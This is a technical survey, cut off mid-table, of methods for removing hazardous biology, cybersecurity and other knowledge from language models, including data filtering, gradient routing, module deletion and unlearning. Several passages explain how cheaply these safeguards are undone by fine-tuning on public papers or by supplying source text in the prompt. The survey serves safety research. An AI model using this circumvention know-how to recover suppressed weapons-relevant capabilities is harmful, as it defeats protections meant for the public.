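In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained a family of 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models trained on filtered data to lack the biology knowledge that the WMDP benchmark uses as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from papers that specialists had collected for WMDP. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the data, as do about 92% of documents in the main part of training. The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that scores how likely each flagged document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The conference version, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), gives some miniature examples. A sentence about the steps for creating a pathogen fails both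 stages. The blocklist flags advice to cover your cough because it contains the word "pathogens", but the classifier lets it through.

O'Brien and colleagues combined the stages in several ways. Their "strong" filter drops every document the blocklist catches. Their "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, then adds the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contain many more scientific papers. They replaced what the weak filter removed from those last 50 billion tokens with documents that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared.

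| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, each answer rated alone | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong (blocklist only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak (classifier added at the end) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score about 25% in either WMDP format. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full set of biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. The multiple-choice column covers the remaining 868. In the next column, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, which makes such shortcuts harder to use.

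The filtered models show almost no knowledge of the subject on the second measure, but they keep roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the first. The difference could come from leftover knowledge or test-taking tricks, and a developer who reported only one measure could claim either complete or partial removal, depending on which it chose.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what they had missed by fine-tuning each one for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, including papers that the WMDP questions came from. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the work, reports in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that the filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when the unwanted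 topic comes up. A little fine-tuning on the biology papers undid it, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia fine-tuning had no effect on what the filtered models knew about WMDP's subjects.

This is strong resistance by the standards of the field, but it's cheap to overcome. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing, and they treat it as enough to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But the papers used in their own attack came from PubMed, a public database, so an attacker would mainly need the expertise to choose them.

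### A score for harmfulness

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that the models trained on filtered and unfiltered data saw the same number of examples.

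At a filter threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. That margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for ordinary chemistry and biology, code, prose, mathematics and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model was not far above chance, which left little room for a larger drop. The researchers did not test how quickly fine-tuning would reverse the drop.

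They compared six classifiers, from matching a list of dangerous names to giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of written rules. They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they had language models write some. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary science questions. Claude with the written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances how much of the harmful text a classifier catches against how much of the text it flags is harmful.) A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

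Claude was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to recheck what the small model flagged. With this check, filtering no longer reduced WMDP performance but slightly raised it. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier can agree almost perfectly with its examples and still be poor at identifying which documents teach a model the subject.

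### Filtering words within documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. Their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep.

About 77% of the documents contained medical tokens. The researchers' document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but about half of the tokens in those documents were not medical, so a document filter would have removed those tokens unnecessarily.

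The researchers tried two ways of filtering tokens. In masking, the model still receives the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. Removal replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it.

In models with 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford varied the share of text they filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology. To compare models of different sizes, they asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If *C* is the computing power that went into the filtered model and *C′* the amount that gives an unfiltered model the same prediction error, then

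slowdown = *C* / *C′*.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. Each model's training data was roughly proportional to its size, so computing power grows with the square of the number of weights, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. In medicine, the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights did about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million, and a document-filtered model of the same size matched an ordinary one with about 330 million.

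Both kinds of filter had a larger effect in larger models, because as models grew, the unfiltered ones improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones did. A larger filtered model therefore falls further short of what it would have known without the filter, but it doesn't necessarily know less medicine than a smaller filtered model.

Prediction error makes token filtering look more effective than it is, because masking directly stops the model from learning to predict the masked words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on exams and consumer health questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained on filtered documents correctly linked botulism to food but got the details wrong. Token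 filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect scores in other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison with their own models and found a less one-sided result. At about one billion weights, token filtering raised the error on medical questions by 3.04, compared with 1.27 for document filtering. It also raised the error on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44, so the harm to biology grew almost in proportion to the effect on medicine. Unlike Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi didn't adjust the two filters to remove equal amounts of medicine, so the results don't directly conflict, but they suggest that a finer filter isn't always more selective.

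Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much fine-tuning on PubMed articles a filtered model needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered one. It took about 100,000 tokens after document filtering, roughly the length of one book, and 230,000 after token filtering. When they added occasional training steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text, it took about two million. These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, but the two studies measured recovery differently. A model may get better at predicting PubMed articles largely by learning their style, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts.

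### One passage, two grains

Here is an invented note of the kind that comes with a software update:

> Version 2.4 loads large photos faster and adds a dark theme. It also fixes a crash caused by photos with a negative width. These photos made the program write past the end of its buffer, which could let an attacker run code. Thanks to everyone who sent us test photos.

Suppose a developer wants to remove knowledge of security flaws. A document filter has to keep or remove all of a 47-word document, while a token filter can remove some of its tokens and keep the rest.

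| Filter | What it removes | Words left |
|---|---|---|
| Document, lenient | Nothing | 47 |
| Document, strict | The whole note | 0 |
| Token, narrow | "which could let an attacker run code" | 40 |
| Token, broad | Everything from "a photo with a negative width" to "run code" | 24 |

The narrow token filter leaves the description of the flaw in the text. A model could still learn from it that negative widths make programs write where they shouldn't, and it might infer from other programming texts how an attacker could use that. The broad filter removes the description too, but it would also remove a lot of ordinary debugging advice. Filtering by token keeps the dark theme and the thank-you, but it doesn't settle whether the description of the bug counts as security or programming.

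### The filter as a definition

Each study answers that kind of question through its examples, its labeller and its threshold.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the subject | Papers collected for WMDP, plus rewritten versions and labelled web pages | Labelled harmful text; answers to WMDP questions for comparing classifiers | Tokens that activate medical features in the model Gemma 2 |
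| What does the labelling | Blocklist, then a classifier | A small fine-tuned language model | A classifier with 224 million weights in each of two halves |
| Threshold | Two terms; then a score of 0.0105 | A score of 0.939 | The score with the best F1 |

Features here are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers match with concepts, such as references to pharmaceutical research. Rathi and Radford had Claude judge which of Gemma's features were medical, which gave them 600. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained their own classifier, which needs much less compute, to imitate these labels.

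Rathi and Radford wrote a definition of "medicine" for Claude to work from, based mainly on the topics in the medical exams that they would later use as tests. It includes virology, neurology, human physiology and medical genetics but excludes psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery, which shows how much judgement goes into defining the word. A developer who removed "medicine" in this sense could truthfully say so even though the model might still know how epidemics spread.

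In all three studies, the test helped to define the subject. This is most direct in Deep Ignorance, where the filter was trained on some of the papers that the WMDP questions were based on. Such a filter is bound to be good at removing the material WMDP covers. A low score on a different test of the same subject, based on other sources, would be better evidence that the subject had been removed.

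Thresholds can matter as much as examples. O'Brien and colleagues removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which took out about 5% of the documents in the last part of training. With a threshold of 0.5 they would have removed only 2%. They preferred to remove too much, and what they found in a few samples of the discarded text bears this out:

- an encyclopedia entry about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19
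- a programmer's question about making compiled software harder to reverse-engineer
- a report on oil prices during the pandemic
- a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease
- a short article on combining antibiotics

The first three are plain mistakes. The last two are medicine, which the filter was not supposed to target, and more such losses are likely because the blocklist includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". O'Brien and colleagues found little sign of damage in their general tests, but they left virology and medical genetics out of their separate test of harmless biology because these overlap too much with WMDP. A filter is most likely to do harm in the fields closest to the boundary, where it's also hardest to tell whether a lower score reflects unintended damage or successful removal.

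Better labels would not remove the whole problem. Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. A public database lists which proteins come from viruses, so the researchers could remove exactly those from the training data. In their largest model, which had three billion weights, removing them reduced the agreement between laboratory results and the model's predictions about the effects of mutations in viral proteins by an average of 0.124, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

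The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering probably had more performance to remove there. Filtering weakened the model on viral proteins on average, but barely did so for influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time in the most expensive case.

### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the WMDP collection. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the right abstract in the prompt, they scored close to the unfiltered model. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read a scientific text and apply it.

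Circuit breaking made the models worse at answering even when they were given the abstract, so the two methods together protected against more than either one alone. But every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can look something up, a person with the same search tool can too, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for a capable agent that can read hundreds of papers and work out which details matter, since that is the part a novice would find hard.

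There is less evidence about skills, because none of the three studies tried to filter one out. Older work suggests that this would be difficult. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional scraps of it in English training documents. The protein models provide another hint, because filtering hurt predictions of how well a mutated virus functions more than predictions of how stable its proteins are. Maiwald and colleagues think that some kinds of prediction transfer better than others from non-viral proteins. If so, a model may learn the general part of a task from the remaining data and lose only the part specific to the removed subject.

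Filtering has also worked poorly on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic or other harmful text. The models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

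Hacking falls in between, because it takes particular facts as well as general programming skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the open questions because attack and defence are so closely intertwined. The paper also asks whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. None of the three experiments tested exploit writing, so they don't show whether this can happen with that skill.

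### The dispute over precision

An Anthropic employee who works on safeguards has since publicly explained why the company did not choose filtering as its protection against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and effective filtering would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred to check requests and answers with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

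One of the Deep Ignorance researchers replied that this account left out most of what a reader would need to judge it, including how careful the filter was, how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost, and whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks. It also left out whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field. In the researcher's own project, replacing the flagged documents with general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The researcher agreed that simple filters will struggle to be precise, but thought there was too little public evidence to say how precise a good filter could be.

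Both sides may be right about what they measured. A filter can bring a small model close to chance on factual questions and still leave a much stronger model useful to someone planning an attack. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, filtering left two thirds of the model's lead over guessing intact. That fits the more pessimistic view, but the result comes from one filter at one threshold. EleutherAI draws nearly the opposite lesson from its own experiments, in which models lost almost 10% of their training documents with little harm to their general scores. It now worries more about removing too little than too much.

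The disagreement also depends on who controls the model. A company that serves a closed model can watch requests, so it has less reason to filter out useful science. The researcher stressed that open-weight models lack this protection. For closed models, the researcher suggested training on filtered data first, then training a copy further on the removed material for registered scientists. Rathi and Radford make a similar proposal and expect the extra training to cost the developer fairly little, since most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. The public would lose access to some specialised biology, but a registered virologist could still get help with a vaccine.

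## Experiments that delete or alter parts of the model

A developer who filters training data has to decide what counts as the capability before training begins, and each training run produces one model with one set of gaps. Changing the model itself is more flexible, and researchers have tried two ways of doing it. They can label some of the training text and steer what the model learns from it into parts that they later delete, or they can edit the weights of a finished model. Both methods still require someone to decide what the capability includes.

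### Routing what a model learns

During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error in the model's predictions. Each training step uses these quantities, called gradients, to adjust the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Ordinarily, any document can change any weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. Learning proceeds as usual where the mask is 1, and the text has no effect on learning where it is 0. The model still uses all its parts to make predictions, so the mask controls only where learning happens.

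One test used a model with 303 million weights, in which each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. The training method directed what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single position in that list. After training, that position also had strong links to Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, although the method had not been applied to any of those words.

Once part of a model has begun to specialise, training on related text tends to add to that part even when the text has no label. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It helps a developer whose labels miss some dangerous documents, but a developer who wanted to delete the model's knowledge of California and keep its knowledge of Oregon might lose some of both.

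The researchers then used routing to remove a subject from a small model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that contained the word "forest", "tree" or "woodland", about a fifth of the total. They added new neurons to some layers, routed selected words from those stories to the new neurons, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this worked better than every alternative they tried, including filtering. The unit removed here is a keyword, since a story about a picnic belongs to the forget set if it mentions a tree.

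### Reserving part of the model for one subject

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the subject to be removed.
2. When the model reads text with that subject's label, it uses all its weights, but only the reserved ones change.
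3. When the model reads text that is clearly about something else, the reserved part is off, so the other weights learn to work without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, the model trains in the ordinary way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The first experiment removed Spanish from a model with 64 million weights that had learned from English and Spanish children's stories. To imitate imperfect labelling, Shilov and colleagues left some of the Spanish unlabelled, 144 million tokens in one run. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. If the labels had been used to filter the training data instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The unlabelled Spanish had less effect after deletion in larger models, although the largest had only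 64 million weights.

The second experiment is closer to a real removal. It used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, and the forget set was every article that an automatic classifier placed in biology. Two comparison models were trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed the same biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of error on other subjects, the SGTM model had a higher error on biology than either filtered model. Its error on the neighbouring sciences fell between theirs. Biology facts in medical articles seem to have gone partly into the reserved weights, while the medical knowledge stayed in the model.

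SGTM needed about 5 or 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. It also did well in a relearning test, which measures how much fine-tuning on the removed subject a model needs to match an ordinary one. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology, the same as the strictly filtered model, while the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model edited after training to remove its biology knowledge needed only 13 million.

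These models were too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so all the results concern how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues also expect that users could get around SGTM, as they can with filtering, by putting the missing information into the prompt.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

SGTM removes one subject. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) so that a developer could remove any combination of several subjects from a single model. Every layer has a large core network and several much smaller modules, one for each subject. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. This text always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. General text updates the core as usual, and a random module is occasionally switched on so that the core learns to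 work with or without it. To remove virology, the developer switches off its module.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language account of the same research, describes the general weights as frozen while the model reads virology. In the main experiment, however, virology text changed those weights about half the time. This setting is a compromise, because letting the general weights learn from virology text makes the model better at virology but the separation less complete.

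The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp stood in for a specialised or private body of code. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations.

To compare domains, Roland and colleagues converted prediction errors into amounts of training. Let B be an ordinary model trained on everything, and let L(s) be its error on domain D after s training steps. The inverse, L⁻¹, turns an error back into the number of steps that B needed to reach it. If ℓ(M, D) is the error of model M on that domain, the compute ratio is

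CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D)).

If B trained for 10,000 steps and M predicts virology as well as B did after 6,000, M's compute ratio for virology is 0.6. The developer wants a ratio near 1 for domains it is keeping and a low ratio for domains it is removing.

With complete labels, GRAM came close to filtering on both counts, using about a fifth of the training compute for five different combinations. It also resisted relearning from a small sample of text about as well as filtering did. The difference was larger when only half the training data had labels, with the removed domains at a compute ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter treats unlabelled virology as general text, so the model learns it anyway. GRAM trains every part of the model on unlabelled text, and the virology module apparently learns much of the virology. Roland and colleagues attribute this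 to absorption but have not confirmed it directly.

They used a set of children's stories with topic tags to find out how many units one model could keep separate. As the number of removable topics rose from 4 to 20, performance on the kept topics stayed close to the ordinary model's, and general performance held at about 0.88. The model became slightly better at predicting the removed topics but remained clearly worse on them than on the kept ones. The total amount of removable text stayed the same, so each topic had less text as the number of topics grew.

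The story results also suggest that little may belong to a unit alone. In a run with four removable topics, the model had a compute ratio of 0.61 on stories about "a deadline or time limit" after removal. A filtered model, trained without any stories from that category, had a ratio of 0.65 because it had learned most of what it needed to predict them from the other stories. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more from text specific to a domain, which would explain why removal had a greater effect as their models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

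Although Roland and colleagues define capabilities by task, the compute ratio measures only how well a model predicts a kind of text. For cybersecurity, that text was research papers. A model that predicts security papers badly might still turn a vendor's notice into an exploit, since ordinary program code was part of the general data and stayed in the core. Roland and colleagues note that prediction error usually tracks performance on tasks but may not fully reflect it. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. One reason for caution is entanglement. In some subjects, what a developer wants to remove may overlap too much with what it wants to keep for any method to separate the two.

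### Moving knowledge within a finished model

Gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM all require training a model from the beginning, so they don't help a developer that already has a trained model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method that moves knowledge around inside a trained model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token.

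1. In every layer, REX finds the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with ordinary text. It adds a copy of each and weakens the originals.
2. Training continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts. Ordinary text has to manage without them and changes only the old ones. The router learns to send each kind of text to the right place.
3. The developer deletes the new experts.
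4. A short cleanup scrambles the model's internal activity on whatever hazardous text it still recognises.

Jin and colleagues tried this on three models, using WMDP as the test. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5, removing the new experts cut the biology score from 80.8% to 32.4%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by less than three points. As a check on another model, Intern-S2, they instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen old experts, and the biology score hardly changed, which suggests that the new experts carry the knowledge.

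Other parts of the model also carry the capability. The table shows results for Qwen3.5 at each stage of the process and compares them with those of RMU, the best of nine other unlearning methods on this test. The fine-tuning used general instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% |
| REX, experts deleted but no cleanup | 62.9% |
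| REX, experts deleted and cleanup done | 32.4% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the experts attached, then deleted | 42.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% |
| RMU | 44.1% |
| RMU, after fine-tuning | 78.3% |

Deleting the experts left a score of 62.9%, so much of the knowledge was still in the old experts and in the parts of the model used for all text. The cleanup lowered scores by a further 30.5 to 36.6 points across the three models.

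The main comparison, a rise from 32.4% to 42.8% for REX against 44.1% to 78.3% for RMU, describes fine-tuning by the developer, who can attach the new experts, let them absorb any returning biology, and delete them again before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the cleaned model without them, its score returned to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before the cleanup. The same thing happened with Intern-S2, and Google's Gemma 4 regained more than half of what it had lost in the cleanup. The fine-tuning data contained no life science, so the models could hardly have relearned the biology from it. The cleanup had suppressed the remaining knowledge, and only deleting the experts had a lasting effect.

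REX did better on cybersecurity. Qwen3.5's score fell from 57.6% to 28.2% and reached only 35.9% after fine-tuning without the experts. But the score was much lower to begin with, so there was less to recover.

The side effects were mostly in neighbouring subjects. When REX removed hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75% of the loss on MMLU, though they make up only 15% of its questions. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% in these subjects after the full procedure, compared with 85.8% after the cleanup step alone. A developer could describe the result as a model without weapons-related biology, but it would also be noticeably worse for a medical student. Deleting the cybersecurity experts from Gemma 4 had a less predictable effect, lowering its score on school mathematics from 63.1% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning restored most of this.

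### Scrambling a topic after training

REX's cleanup step uses RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a standard point of comparison in this field. Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with WMDP. It requires only some fine-tuning with an unusual objective, not a special architecture or a new training run.

At a chosen layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers. RMU pushes this list toward a fixed random direction when the text comes from the forget set, and keeps it close to the original when the text comes from the retain set. As Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write it, the quantity to minimise is

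E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the altered model's list of numbers for token t, h₀(t) is the original model's, and u is the random direction. c sets how far to push, α sets how much weight the retain set gets, and E is the average over the texts in each set. The unit is whatever the forget set has in common that makes the model represent it differently from the retain set, since the formula doesn't refer to a particular fact or task.

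On Qwen3.5, RMU almost halved the biology score while the overall MMLU score stayed at 82.4%. It damaged the overall score far less than REX did, but was also much easier to undo. Both results may occur because the edit stops later layers from using what the model knows about a topic without removing that knowledge. Whatever else depends on the knowledge can then stay intact, and a modest amount of further training can make the knowledge usable again.

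Other edits have a similar problem. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, 2025) ran hundreds of small experiments with different methods. Almost all of them raised the model's error on the forget set, but relearning usually brought it straight back down. Their method trains a copy of the model to relearn the subject and calculates the unlearning changes from that copy, where the suppressed knowledge is active again. It applies a change to the real model only if it wouldn't increase the error on the retain set. After relearning, this method did 40% better than an earlier one designed to resist tampering, according to their summary.

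One of the two targets was a skill, writing Python, which makes this a rare attempt to unlearn something other than a body of facts. The researchers removed comments from the code so that the model wouldn't unlearn English as well. The retain set was encyclopedia text, so the experiment tests whether a model can lose Python and keep English prose. It doesn't test whether the model can still write in other programming languages, which share most of the same ideas. A developer who wanted to remove exploit writing would face this harder problem of removing one skill while keeping closely related ones.

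Relearning is a better test of removal than a single score, but the choice of fine-tuning data matters. If researchers fine-tune on the same facts they test, the model may be learning them for the first time, as a filtered model would. Shilov and colleagues compared their model with filtered ones for this reason. For future work, Sondej and colleagues recommend a sharper test, which is to fine-tune on some of the removed facts and check whether different ones return. The fine-tuning in the REX experiments comes close to this, since the biology came back without any life-science text.

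### Twenty-four tasks and one small model

Most of these experiments remove a subject, but *SCALPEL* tries to remove tasks, or at least capabilities with task-like names. It assumes that a capability is spread over many parts of a model, each of which also serves other capabilities, so it adds a small correction to the weights in every layer instead of deleting parts. The correction's very simple mathematical form limits how much it can change. Training adjusts the correction until the model assigns a wrong answer the same probability as the right one, with a penalty for altering the model's activity on general text.

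The researchers applied this separately to each of 24 capabilities in a Llama model with about a billion weights. The table shows a selection. The last column gives the model's average score on a separate set of questions from all 24 capabilities. That average was 0.497 before any change.

| Capability removed | Score before | Score after | Average afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 0.516 |
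| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 0.480 |
| Language translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 0.513 |
| Common sense reasoning | 94.9% | 56.4% | 0.379 |
| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 0.415 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 0.519 |

Only spatial reasoning improved, from 72.5% to 75%. The test sets had between about 20 and 40 questions, and one more correct answer out of 40 would produce that rise, so the edit probably had no effect.

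The last column shows that removing mathematics or translation did not visibly harm performance on the other tasks, while removing common sense lowered the average by almost a quarter. Removing language generation made the model more than four times as bad at predicting ordinary text, on the usual scale, but it still answered most of the test questions correctly. The researchers suspect that broad abilities such as dialogue and language generation depend on parts of the model that many other abilities also use.

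The clean results need some caution because the tests are narrow. The translation test consists of questions such as the French for "cat", and the moral reasoning test includes whether it is wrong to steal. The mathematics score of 0% is also odd. According to the paper, a model scores a point when it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model that couldn't tell them apart should get about half right by chance. Unless the two answers nearly always tied and ties counted as errors, a score of 0% suggests that the model had learned to prefer the wrong answer, which requires some ability to recognise the right one. *SCALPEL* also has no relearning test, so it can't show whether any of the 24 capabilities had gone or was only suppressed.

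### Toxic language and dual-use questions

Removing a behavioral tendency may require a different method from removing knowledge. Atil and colleagues tried to remove dangerous knowledge and toxic language from four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. When they used an objective like RMU's for toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2 to 3%. They then trained simple classifiers to find the direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic text from other text. This direction changed from layer to layer, so they pushed the activity away from it at nine layers, and toxicity fell by 6 to 24%.

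Even the better result leaves most of the toxicity in place. This fits what O'Brien and colleagues suspect, that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies. Removing knowledge has limits too. Atil and colleagues designed an improved version of RMU to remove dangerous knowledge, and it scored best on three of the models but zero on Llama 3.1. The measure they used drops to zero when a model does no better than guessing on general knowledge.

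Intent is harder still, because a harmful request and a harmless one may draw on the same knowledge. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked with 2,595 pairs of such requests, for instance one about checking a security patch and one about attacking the flaw it fixes. The method records which directions in the model's internal activity the harmless requests use most, then trains the model away from hazardous text while blocking any change along those directions. If V is a matrix whose columns are the protected directions, the update ΔW becomes

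ΔW (I − V Vᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Any activity that lies entirely within the protected directions gives zero when multiplied by the bracket, so the update can't affect it.

On a small version of Qwen3.5, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it still answered every harmless one. Ronchetti calls this 100% accuracy on harmless requests, but the measure counts whether the model complied, not whether its answers were right. The model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions barely changed, from 49.3% to 48.0%, so it refused more often but kept nearly all the knowledge those questions test. A third model, SmolLM3, almost never refused anything at the start, and the method didn't teach it to refuse. Ronchetti suggests that the training mainly strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse.

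The cybersecurity score did fall substantially on one model, IBM's Granite, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Protecting more directions reduced the damage but left more of the hazardous knowledge in place. Ronchetti reports that the edited Qwen model showed no recovery during relearning, but editing had lowered its score by only about a point, so there was almost nothing to recover.

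### From single facts to broad tasks

Single facts are the smallest units and should be the easiest to remove, but even they can be hard to count. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, uses facts that each link two things, such as a film and its director, and checks that neighbouring facts survive. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) splits the topic of one event into a summary and 20 details. In its example, a rocket booster and the seal that failed inside it have to be counted as two facts, because a model could forget either one and remember the other.

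Tests on invented facts also make unlearning look easier than it is. Researchers often fine-tune a model on facts about fictional people or places and then try to remove those facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared invented facts with real ones about famous faces and landmarks, which models for text and images had learned in pretraining. The invented facts disappeared much faster. They had few connections to other things the model had learned, and unlearning may have needed only to reverse the recent fine-tuning.

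Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) report the cleanest separation of real knowledge in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia so that they could switch off any one of about six million articles. Each article uses its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, plus 500 neurons shared by every article. A fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's combination of neurons, where few other texts interfere with it. A fact that many articles mention tends to be stored in the shared neurons.

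After an article was switched off, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article and kept those that related articles also contained. It behaved much like a model retrained without the article. A few of the facts found only in the article survived, but the retrained model could also work those out. Two standard unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as fast as the facts unique to the article. In a separate experiment with the *Harry Potter* books, the removal withstood relearning, which reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

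Deleting only the neurons specific to one article would satisfy a newspaper that asked a developer to withdraw it. It wouldn't remove a dangerous technique that many sources describe, because the technique would still be stored in the shared neurons.

| Unit | Experiment | What the model lost | Cost to the rest | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
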